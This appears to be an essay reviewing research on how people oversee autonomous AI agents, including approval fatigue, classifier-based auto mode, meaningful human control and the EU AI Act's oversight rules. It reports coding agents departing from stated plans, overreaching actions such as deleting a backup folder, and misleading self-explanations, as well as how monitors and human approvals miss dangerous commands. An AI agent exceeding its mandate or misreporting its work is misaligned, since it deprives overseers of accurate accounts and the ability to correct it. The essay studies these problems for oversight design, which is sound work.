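Forty-five minutes into the mission, the supervisor knows that the agent is on its way, why it is travelling and what it will do next, even if she has heard nothing from it. If it then sends the word "monitoring", she can infer that it found a target. The agent only needs to report departures from the plan, so an hour of autonomous work might take a few seconds of her attention. Afterwards, a debriefing can show her how it made its decisions and let her correct it for the next mission.

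Miller draws partly on model reconciliation, the idea that people who share an understanding of a task have less to explain to each other while they do it. He also cites a meta-analysis of 46 samples and 2,136 people in which debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average. Those findings concern human teams, and a debriefing with a machine may not work as well.

Experiments on agent transparency seem to challenge Miller's starting point, since people who watched the robotic mule or commanded unmanned vehicles reported no extra workload when they received more information. Miller answers that studies have rarely looked at people who were already overloaded, and that questionnaires measure effort only crudely. If he is right, an explanation that adds no workload in calm conditions could still be a dangerous distraction during an emergency.

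The approach depends on the agent keeping to its plan or reporting when it doesn't. The coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied often did neither. A supervisor who used the clock to infer what such an agent was doing would sometimes be confident and wrong. Silence can mean that everything is going to plan, that the radio has failed, or that the agent hasn't noticed a problem. Regular signals confirming the current stage would help the supervisor detect a radio failure, but not a problem the agent has missed.

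Bainbridge's objection to classroom teaching also applies. A briefing on how the robot estimates floor strength won't help the commander much if she has never compared an estimate with a real floor. She would learn more from a few simulated missions in which she predicted the robot's choices and saw where she was wrong.

*Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing a combination of these methods on a system that defends against small drones. The system recommends countermeasures and, under some conditions, may act by itself. Operators could be confused when it did so, because they did not know the conditions. The system also gave no reason when a countermeasure was unavailable. Under the plan, training would cover the system's purpose, and a briefing would explain how it will approach the mission. During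 the mission, the operator could turn the amount of explanation up or down, and a review afterwards would cover what the system did. Researchers could then test whether people who understand the system beforehand need less explanation from it under pressure.

A debriefing can't undo permanent harm. For actions that could cause such harm, the supervisor has to decide in advance when the agent may take them, or the agent has to stop and ask first.

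## Whether more autonomy reduces the need for explanation

If overseers can follow only a small share of what a highly autonomous system does, it matters whether they need to follow the rest. Lift passengers don't ask why the lift stopped at another floor first, and this does no harm. But machines acting on their own have also caused accidents that the people present didn't understand in time to prevent. Whether a system is more like the lift or like those machines depends mostly on how often it makes mistakes, how much harm they do, and whether anyone could still stop them.

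### Reliable systems and proven records

People delegate work so that they don't have to think about every step. A manager who studies each decision her purchasing agent makes might almost as well do the purchasing herself. If the agent is nearly always right, most of its explanations will only confirm good decisions, and after reading enough of them she may reasonably rely on its record instead.

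Requiring some machines to give reasons would be dangerous. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives the examples of airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which have to act before any person could intervene. It accepts that proven designs of this kind can work with less human supervision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes collision avoidance systems that can swerve an aircraft out of another's path. Pilots normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, for example if the other aircraft's pilot is clearly overriding the system on that aircraft.

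In these cases, however, someone else has already studied how the system works. Shneiderman would allow less supervision only with careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring during use, and he wants independent bodies such as regulators, certifiers and insurers to check the machines. The pilot likewise relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If a system has a good record, its user may not need reasons during an emergency, but engineers still need them before the system enters service and after something goes wrong.

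### Larger tasks and costlier mistakes

The main counterargument is that people who give a system more autonomy usually also give it decisions with more serious consequences. Once the purchasing agent has handled office supplies well for a year, the company may let it negotiate contracts. A mistake in a paper order costs little, and the manager can catch it when she approves the order. If the agent signs a bad contract without asking, the supplier may have started production and other departments may have changed their plans before she finds out.

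Some mistakes also spread too fast for anyone to contain. Shneiderman cites flash crashes, in which high-speed trading programs caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. He says market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs of the trades. They can do this because trades are reversible, unlike a search robot commander's decision to send rescuers onto a floor that then collapses.

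Confidence in a system can lead people to explain it too little. Shneiderman's example is MCAS, the automatic flight-control system involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Pilots most needed an explanation of the system when it failed. But according to Shneiderman, its designers believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to switch to manual control.

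### When an explanation is worth reading

A simple rule makes it possible to compare these arguments. Reading an explanation is worthwhile if

chance of error × added chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of reading

The added chance is how much likelier the overseer is to catch an error if she reads the explanation than if she doesn't. With invented figures for the purchasing agent, the left-hand side comes to:

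| Work | Chance of error | Added chance of catching it | Loss avoided | Value of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, early agent | 5% | 0.4 | $200 | $4 |
| Small orders, better agent | 0.5% | 0.4 | $200 | $0.40 |
| Contracts, better agent | 0.5% | 0.4 | $20,000 | $40 |

The manager needs the better agent's explanations less than before if the company keeps it on small orders. If the company moves it to contracts, she needs them ten times as much as at the start, even though the agent makes mistakes a tenth as often. In general, the need grows when the cost of a mistake rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

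If reading an explanation takes her ten minutes, at a cost of $10, she should read the explanations for contracts and skip those for small orders, even with the early agent. Explanations for contracts would not be worth reading either if they took more than 40 minutes.

Autonomy can affect every term in the rule, though it isn't one itself. If the agent signs before the manager reads its reasons, she can save only what is still recoverable. If that is a quarter of the contract's cost, reading the reasons is worth $10 instead of $40, barely more than it costs. During a car crash, an explanation from the airbag would be worth nothing to the driver, who could not act on it. It might be very valuable to investigators afterwards, because every car of that model could have the same fault.

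How much an explanation raises the chance of catching an error also depends on its quality. An explanation that only makes a bad decision sound convincing can lower that chance. A careful reader may also reject more good decisions along with the bad ones. If reading explanations leads the manager to reject one extra good contract in every 100, and each needless rejection costs $500, she loses about $5 per contract, so the benefit falls from $40 to $35.

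The person who spends time reading an explanation may not be the one who benefits from it. The manager spends the ten minutes, perhaps with a target for how many contracts she must process, but the company would lose the $20,000. Even if she is neither lazy nor overconfident, she could skip explanations that the company would want her to read.

### How long a record has to be

The rule also gives a rough idea of when a good track record can replace explanations. For contracts, a $10 explanation stops being worth reading once the chance of error is below 0.125%, since 0.00125 × 0.4 × $20,000 = $10. By a common statistical rule of thumb, someone who has seen *n* decisions without an error can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The manager would therefore need to see about 2,400 contracts without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.125%, which would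 take 20 years if the agent signs ten a month.

For small orders, the same explanation is worth reading only if the chance of error is above 12.5%, and about 24 orders without an error would be enough to rule that out. A track record can replace explanations quickly when decisions are frequent and mistakes do little harm. It takes much longer to do so for rare, high-stakes decisions, where people would most like reassurance.

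The record also has to come from conditions like those the system will face next. A lift's record meets this requirement because one trip up a shaft is much like another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier whose record didn't. It learned to tell wolves from huskies and got every new picture right, but it was looking for snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. Its record would not have shown the problem until it was shown a husky in the snow. A faithful explanation of a single correct answer could have exposed it earlier, so reasons can reveal something about future performance that a perfect record can't.

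### Who has to understand the system

The rule weighs the harm from a mistake against the effort of reading explanations. But if a robot's mistake kills a rescuer, her family will also want to know who is responsible, and it won't satisfy them to hear that the commander was efficient about reading explanations.

Meaningful human control is an attempt to set out what it takes for a person to be answerable for an autonomous system. The idea comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics feared a "responsibility gap", in which such a weapon commits what would be a war crime and nobody can fairly take the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a human presence isn't enough to prevent this, because the person may just press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions:

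- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose the commander is willing to risk a rescue team only to save a life. If the robot learns that a room is empty, it should stop recommending that anyone enter.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who helped to design or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

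The classifier that relied on snow fails the tracking condition because it responded to the wrong feature. The tracing condition can fail even when many people are involved. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then no one both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Explaining those limits to the commanders before they deploy the weapon could close this gap.

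Neither condition requires anyone to follow every decision as the system makes it. Some writers hold that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens, while others think proper planning beforehand is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require direct steering, but doubt that current planning procedures ensure enough understanding. A general who uses an autonomous weapon makes fewer decisions during the attack but has more to understand beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what the general should consider before using one, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in the specific place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once.

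Whether someone can meet the tracing condition also depends on what they already know. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, imagines an operator called Mark who asks a medical system for a diagnosis. The diagnosis is wrong, and the treatment makes the patient worse. If Mark has no medical training and no idea how the system works, he can't fairly be held morally responsible, even though he is the only person operating it. The system could try to explain its analysis, but some explanations would require more medical knowledge than Mark could learn from them. The hospital would then need an overseer who already has that knowledge.

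Tiebosch reports the argument that a system can gain autonomy without people losing control, if control means that the machine acts on a person's reasons rather than that the person operates it directly. In this sense, a self-driving car that follows the driver's chosen route and safety preferences can be under her control while her hands are off the wheel. The argument is fair, but this kind of control is harder to observe. A driver can feel whether the steering works, but she needs tests, a relevant record or a faithful explanation to find out whether the car is acting on her reasons.

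### An experiment that varied both autonomy and explanation

To find out whether autonomy changes the need for explanation, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) did this with 72 people and a simulated firefighting robot, based on one that the Rotterdam fire brigade uses. Participants supervised the robot as it searched 14 offices in a burning building for victims. Each task lasted up to 15 minutes and included decisions such as whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first, and whether to send firefighters in to rescue someone.

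The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, and used this to decide whether to make it or hand it to the participant. The researchers had based the estimates on ratings from 54 other people. For a rescue, the formula was

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

where *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse, *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above, and *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. People in the survey became uncomfortable, on average, with a machine deciding once sensitivity passed 4.2. The researchers therefore built one agent that handed over decisions above 3.5 and a more autonomous one that handed over only those above 5.0. For a victim far from the source of the fire, they would act as follows:

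| Minutes left | Temperature | Sensitivity | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Below threshold | 1.56 | Decides | Decides |
| 40 | Above threshold | 4.47 | Hands over | Decides |
| 20 | Above threshold | 5.47 | Hands over | Hands over |

Participants could always take a decision back from the agent or return one to it. Each participant worked with both agents but received only one of three types of explanation. All three types described the situation, the options, who would decide, and the predicted sensitivity. The first type gave only this information. The second also used SHAP to show how much each feature contributed to the sensitivity score. The third also listed possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written beforehand.

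Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent, rating qualities such as how ethical and sincere it was at 5.81 out of 7 on average, against 5.44 for the more autonomous agent (p < 0.005). They did not trust its competence significantly more. In the survey, they agreed more with its choice of who should decide (p < 0.01), and they also overrode that choice less often (p < 0.0001).

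Verhagen and colleagues also calculated a score for meaningful human control from five measures: how much control participants felt they had, what they knew about the situation, what they knew about the agent, whether they intervened at the right times, and how they judged their own and the agent's moral responsibility. The lowest of the five determined the score. It averaged 50.6% with the less autonomous agent and 46.9% with the more autonomous one (p < 0.05).

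The scoring probably explains some of this difference. With the more autonomous agent, participants lost marks if they did not take back decisions rated 4.2 to 5.0. The less autonomous agent had already handed them those decisions, so they could get full marks for intervention by doing nothing. Intervention was the weakest measure in 19% of the scores with the more autonomous agent and 1% with the less autonomous one.

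Explanations of consequences led people to override the agent's allocations more often than either other type of explanation (p < 0.05), mostly by taking more decisions themselves. The effect was small, and explanations made no significant difference to trust, survey agreement or the control score. The result is still useful evidence that an explanation's content matters. A chart of what raised a sensitivity score shows why the agent handed over a decision, but a participant deciding whether to take a decision back from the agent may care more about who could get hurt.

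### What the firefighting results leave open

If autonomy reduced the need for explanation, one might expect explanations to make less difference with the more autonomous agent, which would appear as a statistical interaction between autonomy and explanation. Verhagen and colleagues found no significant interaction on any of their five main outcomes. But with 72 people divided among three types of explanation, they could easily have missed a moderate interaction, so the result doesn't show that explanation matters equally at both levels of autonomy.

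One pattern even suggests that more autonomy doesn't reduce the need for explanation. With the more autonomous agent, people who saw the possible consequences took back a larger share of decisions as sensitivity rose above 4.1, while people who received the other explanations did not. The researchers didn't test this pattern statistically, and they couldn't compare it with the less autonomous agent, which had already handed over every decision that sensitive.

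The experiment also didn't measure whether explanations help people catch mistakes. Both agents followed firefighting guidelines, and a participant who took back a decision wasn't necessarily correcting an error. The 4.2 threshold reflects what people felt comfortable leaving to a machine, not who would decide better. A list of possible harms might just make people more cautious. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how much an explanation raises the chance of catching an error, which the value rule requires. Every participant also received some explanation, since even the most basic version included the options and the predicted sensitivity.

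The less autonomous agent handed participants 71% of decisions and the more autonomous one handed them 19%, but only 53% of participants mentioned this when asked how the agents differed. Some of the rest may have noticed it and written about something else. Of the 38 who mentioned it, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement, which is fairly bold given that it rests on 22 of 72 participants.

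Participants took back only 27% of the decisions rated 4.2 or higher that the more autonomous agent had kept. Some were content to let it decide, and told interviewers that they found it competent and predictable. But people who don't realise how much an agent is deciding can't choose whether to let it. A commander should therefore learn before a mission which decisions her robot will make without her, because even full explanations of the decisions it hands to her won't tell her this.

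The participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and most were aged 18 to 34. The study took them about an hour, and no lives were at stake. Experienced fire officers might recognise dangerous decisions without a list of consequences, or be more reluctant to give up those decisions.

Skraaning and Jamieson's control-room results favoured transparency for automated components but not for whole procedures. These results come from separate experiments, so something other than autonomy may explain the difference. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) reports simulations that varied how much the person and the agent relied on each other, which changed how explanations affected their teamwork. There were also early signs that people judged more accurately how far to trust an agent when they acted jointly with it. Two equally autonomous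 robots might therefore need to explain themselves differently if one works beside its commander and the other works alone.

A stronger test would compare error-catch rates with and without explanations at each level of autonomy, using wrong decisions of known cost.

### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman objects to the assumption that designers must choose between automation and control. He calls Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale "mind-limiting" for this reason, and replaces it with two dimensions:

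| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Digital cameras, surgical robots |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

Ben Shneiderman usually aims for designs that combine high automation with high human control, especially for complex tasks that people don't yet understand well. For example, a surgical robot can steady and refine a surgeon's movements, so the added automation gives her more control over the result and lets her make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach. He doesn't want this combination for every machine, since people ride bicycles partly for the pleasure of mastering them, and an airbag must deploy too quickly for a person to control it.

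Too much automation or too much human control can be dangerous. MCAS is his example of excessive automation. Human control is excessive when it lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could prevent, and he favours devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars or train drivers from taking curves too fast. These devices are autonomous in a narrow way, since they can overrule a person but only within limits that other people set in advance.

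Examples like these show that high automation and high control can coexist, but not how often designers can achieve both or what they must give up to do so. They also suggest why some users need little explanation. A photographer doesn't have to know why her camera set a certain exposure, because she can look at the picture and take another. A surgeon sees each cut as she makes it. The purchasing agent's manager may not see the result of a bad contract for months, and by then she can't just try again, so she needs an explanation, or some other check, to have the control that the photographer gets by looking at the picture.

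Shneiderman claims that a better design could increase both autonomy and human control. The firefighting experiment measured slightly lower control with the more autonomous agent, but this doesn't refute him, because the experiment compared two settings of one design. Verhagen's dissertation describes TEAMS, a system for firefighting robots that attempts to improve both. An operator driving a robot by remote control fully controls its movement, but in thick smoke she may see almost nothing through the camera. TEAMS proposes and explains intermediate destinations, and the robot drives to them by itself. The operator no longer steers, but she may better understand where the robot is going and why.

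### What Article 14 requires

In the European Commission's text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, oversight measures for a high-risk system must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both.

The natural reading of Article 14 is that more autonomy calls for stronger oversight if the risks and context stay the same. But a very autonomous system that can do little harm may need less oversight than a less autonomous one that could do great harm. The value rule gives the same result, although Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which aren't measured in dollars.

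Article 14 requires overseers to understand the system only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and doesn't require a separate explanation of every decision. A provider might meet this requirement with training before use, a good display during use, or explanations on request. This allows for systems like the collision avoidance system, whose users need to understand it beforehand but have no time for explanations in an emergency.

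*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes a "human oversight paradox", in which legal requirements for human control conflict with the autonomous nature of AI systems. Article 14 avoids a direct conflict for most high-risk systems because it requires that people can step in, not that they approve each action. Under a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This limits the system's autonomy, but only at the point where a mistaken match could harm somebody. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

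These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

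For the first group, this is a 16-month delay from the original date of 2 August 2026, listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Regulators will also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options from simple checklists to expensive studies of how well oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and a description of its limits, but only a test with planted errors would show whether overseers press the button when they should.

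## How people oversee software agents in practice

Developers who use coding agents decide many times a day how much to let an agent do alone and how closely to follow its work. Researchers know more about these decisions than about any others people make with AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's public API. Coding agents are fairly easy to oversee, because a developer can run the code, compare it with the old version and undo changes before release. Oversight may be harder in medicine or law.

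### Before, during and after a run

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and twelve used agents daily. They described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

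Some developers set limits by writing standing instructions or listing things the agent must never delete. Others kept the default settings. One used an agent that another team had set up and had no say in which model it ran on.

Planning gave developers a chance to question the agent's reasons. One would ask why it had proposed two classes in the code or laid out the folders in a certain way. Another wrote the crucial lines himself if the agent kept misunderstanding what he wanted. Developers also split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere.

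Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and those who looked only glanced. They noticed trouble mainly from signs such as an unusually long run. One said the agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Another found that correcting an agent mid-run didn't work, so he had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

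Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers skipped live monitoring because their tasks were small. When working on production software, the developers mostly gave agents tasks that took about a minute or less, so they could just wait for the result. The study is therefore weak evidence of how people would supervise an agent that runs for hours.

Developers talked about reviewing the result more than any other kind of oversight. They reviewed more when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. This roughly matches the value rule for reading explanations.

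Review also became harder as developers wrote less of the code themselves. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Whenever an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again in case the fix had changed something else.

These developers got most of their explanations before and after a run, which is when Christopher Miller thinks people should get them. They adopted this arrangement mainly to save time.

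### Four shortcuts

Even with small tasks, a full review often took too long. The developers had therefore adopted four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's work and explanations, and expected problems to stand out.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

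Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often depart from their plans, so relying on the plan is risky. One interviewed developer said he looked at the plan and the result but didn't care what the agent did in between. If the plan said "delete temporary files", he might not find out that the agent had also deleted a backup folder.

Tests are a sounder basis for trust than the agent's description of its code, because they check the code itself. But some developers also had the agent write the tests. An agent that misunderstands a shop's refund policy could build the same mistake into both the code and the test, and the test would pass. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. This would in effect replace explanation with testing, which could work for requirements that somebody has thought to test.

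Skimming can reveal that something is missing. One developer checked that each change matched the reason the agent had given for it, and another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the program, but both relied on the agent's own account.

Trusting an agent's work in an unfamiliar area is the hardest shortcut to defend. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two models can easily make the same mistake. Agents let people take on work they couldn't do alone, but people are least able to judge an agent's reasons on that kind of work, however clearly it gives them, and more reading time wouldn't solve this.

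Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can review, rather than as laziness. That seems fair, but interviews can't show how many mistakes got through. Finding out which shortcuts are safe would require tests with planted errors.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with agents from late 2025 and early 2026, including sessions with Claude Code, its own coding agent. The data show what users did, but not why. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

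Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and they direct their attention better than before.

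The figures could also reflect less oversight. A newcomer can refuse a bad action before it starts, while someone who approves everything automatically has to notice it and interrupt. The extra interruptions may only replace some of those refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of the supervisor's experience.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help (7%). Two developers could therefore interrupt equally often, one to stop the agent from overwriting her work and the other because he gets impatient.

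The most experienced users in the data are unusual, too. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, so experience may not fully explain the difference between them and newcomers.

Data from Anthropic's public interface fit the feared trade-off more closely. A person was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical, but they also give an agent more opportunities to misunderstand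 what the person wants.

The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, which lets the user weigh in before the decision is made. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

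In the usage data, experienced users oversee agents differently, but Anthropic didn't measure whether they catch a larger share of serious errors. They may well have become better at choosing when to step in while following less of what happens in between.

### What people catch when they approve each step

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. It warned of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they approve many requests, most of them harmless. Anthropic had built an "auto mode", in which a classifier (a separate AI model) reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. In August, the company made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers and explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

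By then, users were approving 97% of permission requests. Most requests may be harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single actions. This is plausible, but the comparison is loose, because a developer may reject a plan after changing her mind about what she wants, and a plan usually contains more to disagree with than a routine command.

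Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had at some point either switched off the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking for permission to run a shell command (an instruction that acts directly on the computer).

The main experiment had 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for what they knew only as a coding study:

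1. Each tester worked with the agent in an environment built for the study, not on a project of their own.
2. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command.
3. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran in either case.
4. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

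| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding a person who clicks through every request gave very little extra protection.

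The testers also got worse as they went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole problem, since even fresh testers missed about five in six. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have expected danger. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

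That last possibility limits what the experiment can show about real work, because a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier than everyday cases. In March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions Anthropic had collected in which an agent went further than its user wanted. It blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier rejected safe commands in the later experiment, so readers cannot calculate how well either distinguished safe commands from dangerous ones.

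Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to rate how serious any harm was and classify whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or skills. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions.

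Anthropic is assessing its own product with a comparison it designed, and it benefits commercially if agents run longer without interruption. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeats Anthropic's figures, so it doesn't confirm them independently. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for chance to explain. It is good evidence that people who approve one command after another catch few dangerous ones, but weaker evidence that auto mode is safe enough.

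Anthropic set out to show that auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which is a low standard. In March it had said that auto mode could not simply replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that people review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

Auto mode also gives the agent one less occasion to explain itself, because it no longer has to ask permission before it acts. The experiment suggests that these requests gave most users little protection, so removing them may do little harm. But the developer still needs some way to learn what the agent did and why.

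### Who carries the burden

When an agent goes wrong, people may blame the user who approved its work, even if she had no realistic chance of noticing the problem. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, July 2026), Passi and Singh argue that companies put users of AI agents in this position by giving them responsibility without the means to exercise it.

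The evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing how well coding agents handled ordinary scientific tasks. In one task, an agent had to analyse how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them.

The agent's answer was close enough to pass because the one fly it looked at happened to move at about the average speed. Suppose three flies move at 8, 12 and 16 millimetres a second. An agent that looks only at the second fly answers 12, which is also the average. If the third fly speeds up to 22, the average rises to 14 but the agent still answers 12. Checking the original answer would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it only when they reviewed how the agent had reached that answer.

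Another example shows how specialised a useful explanation can be. An agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher would first look at a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong. This check takes him seconds and replaces a lot of reading, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it. It also misses some errors. If the agent counts video frames from zero in one program and from one in another, every label will be off by a frame and the graph will still look fine.

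The researchers also disagreed about how much to tell the agent beforehand. It did slightly worse with short instructions, which let it choose its own method. Detailed instructions spelled out the steps, but the scientist had to do much of the thinking to write them. An overseer can prevent some mistakes by giving more detail, but she then takes back part of the work she meant to delegate.

Passi and Singh conclude that the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them should share the burden of oversight, so that careful reading is not left to the user alone. Builders should make it easy to trace each part of a result back to the steps behind it. Organisations should give overseers time and training, decide who has the authority to stop an agent, and secure access to its records before anything goes wrong.

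A few cases from one laboratory show how an agent can fail unnoticed, but they can't establish how often this happens. Passi also co-wrote the developer interview study and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so the agreement between these works is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be. Anthropic agrees that constant requests put too much of the burden on users, but its remedy is to have a classifier do most of the reviewing. Neither proposal settles who should be held responsible when the classifier lets a harmful action through.

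### Spending attention better

Instead of asking for approval at every step, designers can direct people's attention elsewhere. Four design choices follow from developers' and researchers' findings, though some have stronger evidence than others.

**Explaining plans instead of single steps.** A developer can spend five minutes on 60 permission requests, at five seconds each, or on one plan. It is hard to tell the purpose of a command such as "delete this folder" from the command alone, while a plan can show what the agent is trying to achieve and which alternatives it rejected. The interviewed developers put much of their effort into plans, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions. But neither source tested whether people catch more errors when they review plans. Because agents abandon so many planned steps, approval of a plan would have to lapse when the agent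 departs from it in an important way.

**Interrupting only for irreversible actions.** Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If agents asked for approval only before these actions, one that takes 1,200 actions an hour would make about ten requests, and its overseer could consider each one properly. Auto mode partly tests this idea, because its classifier looks for irreversible or destructive actions and actions aimed outside the user's own environment. However, Anthropic tested the classifier as a replacement for people and did not test whether people pay more attention when they receive fewer requests. The testers' poor results early in a session suggest that fewer requests alone won't be enough, and that each request should also explain what could go wrong.

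Some serious mistakes can be reversed until somebody relies on them. The fruit-fly analysis did no harm while it stayed on the laboratory's computer, so a rule that flags irreversible actions would never have caught it.

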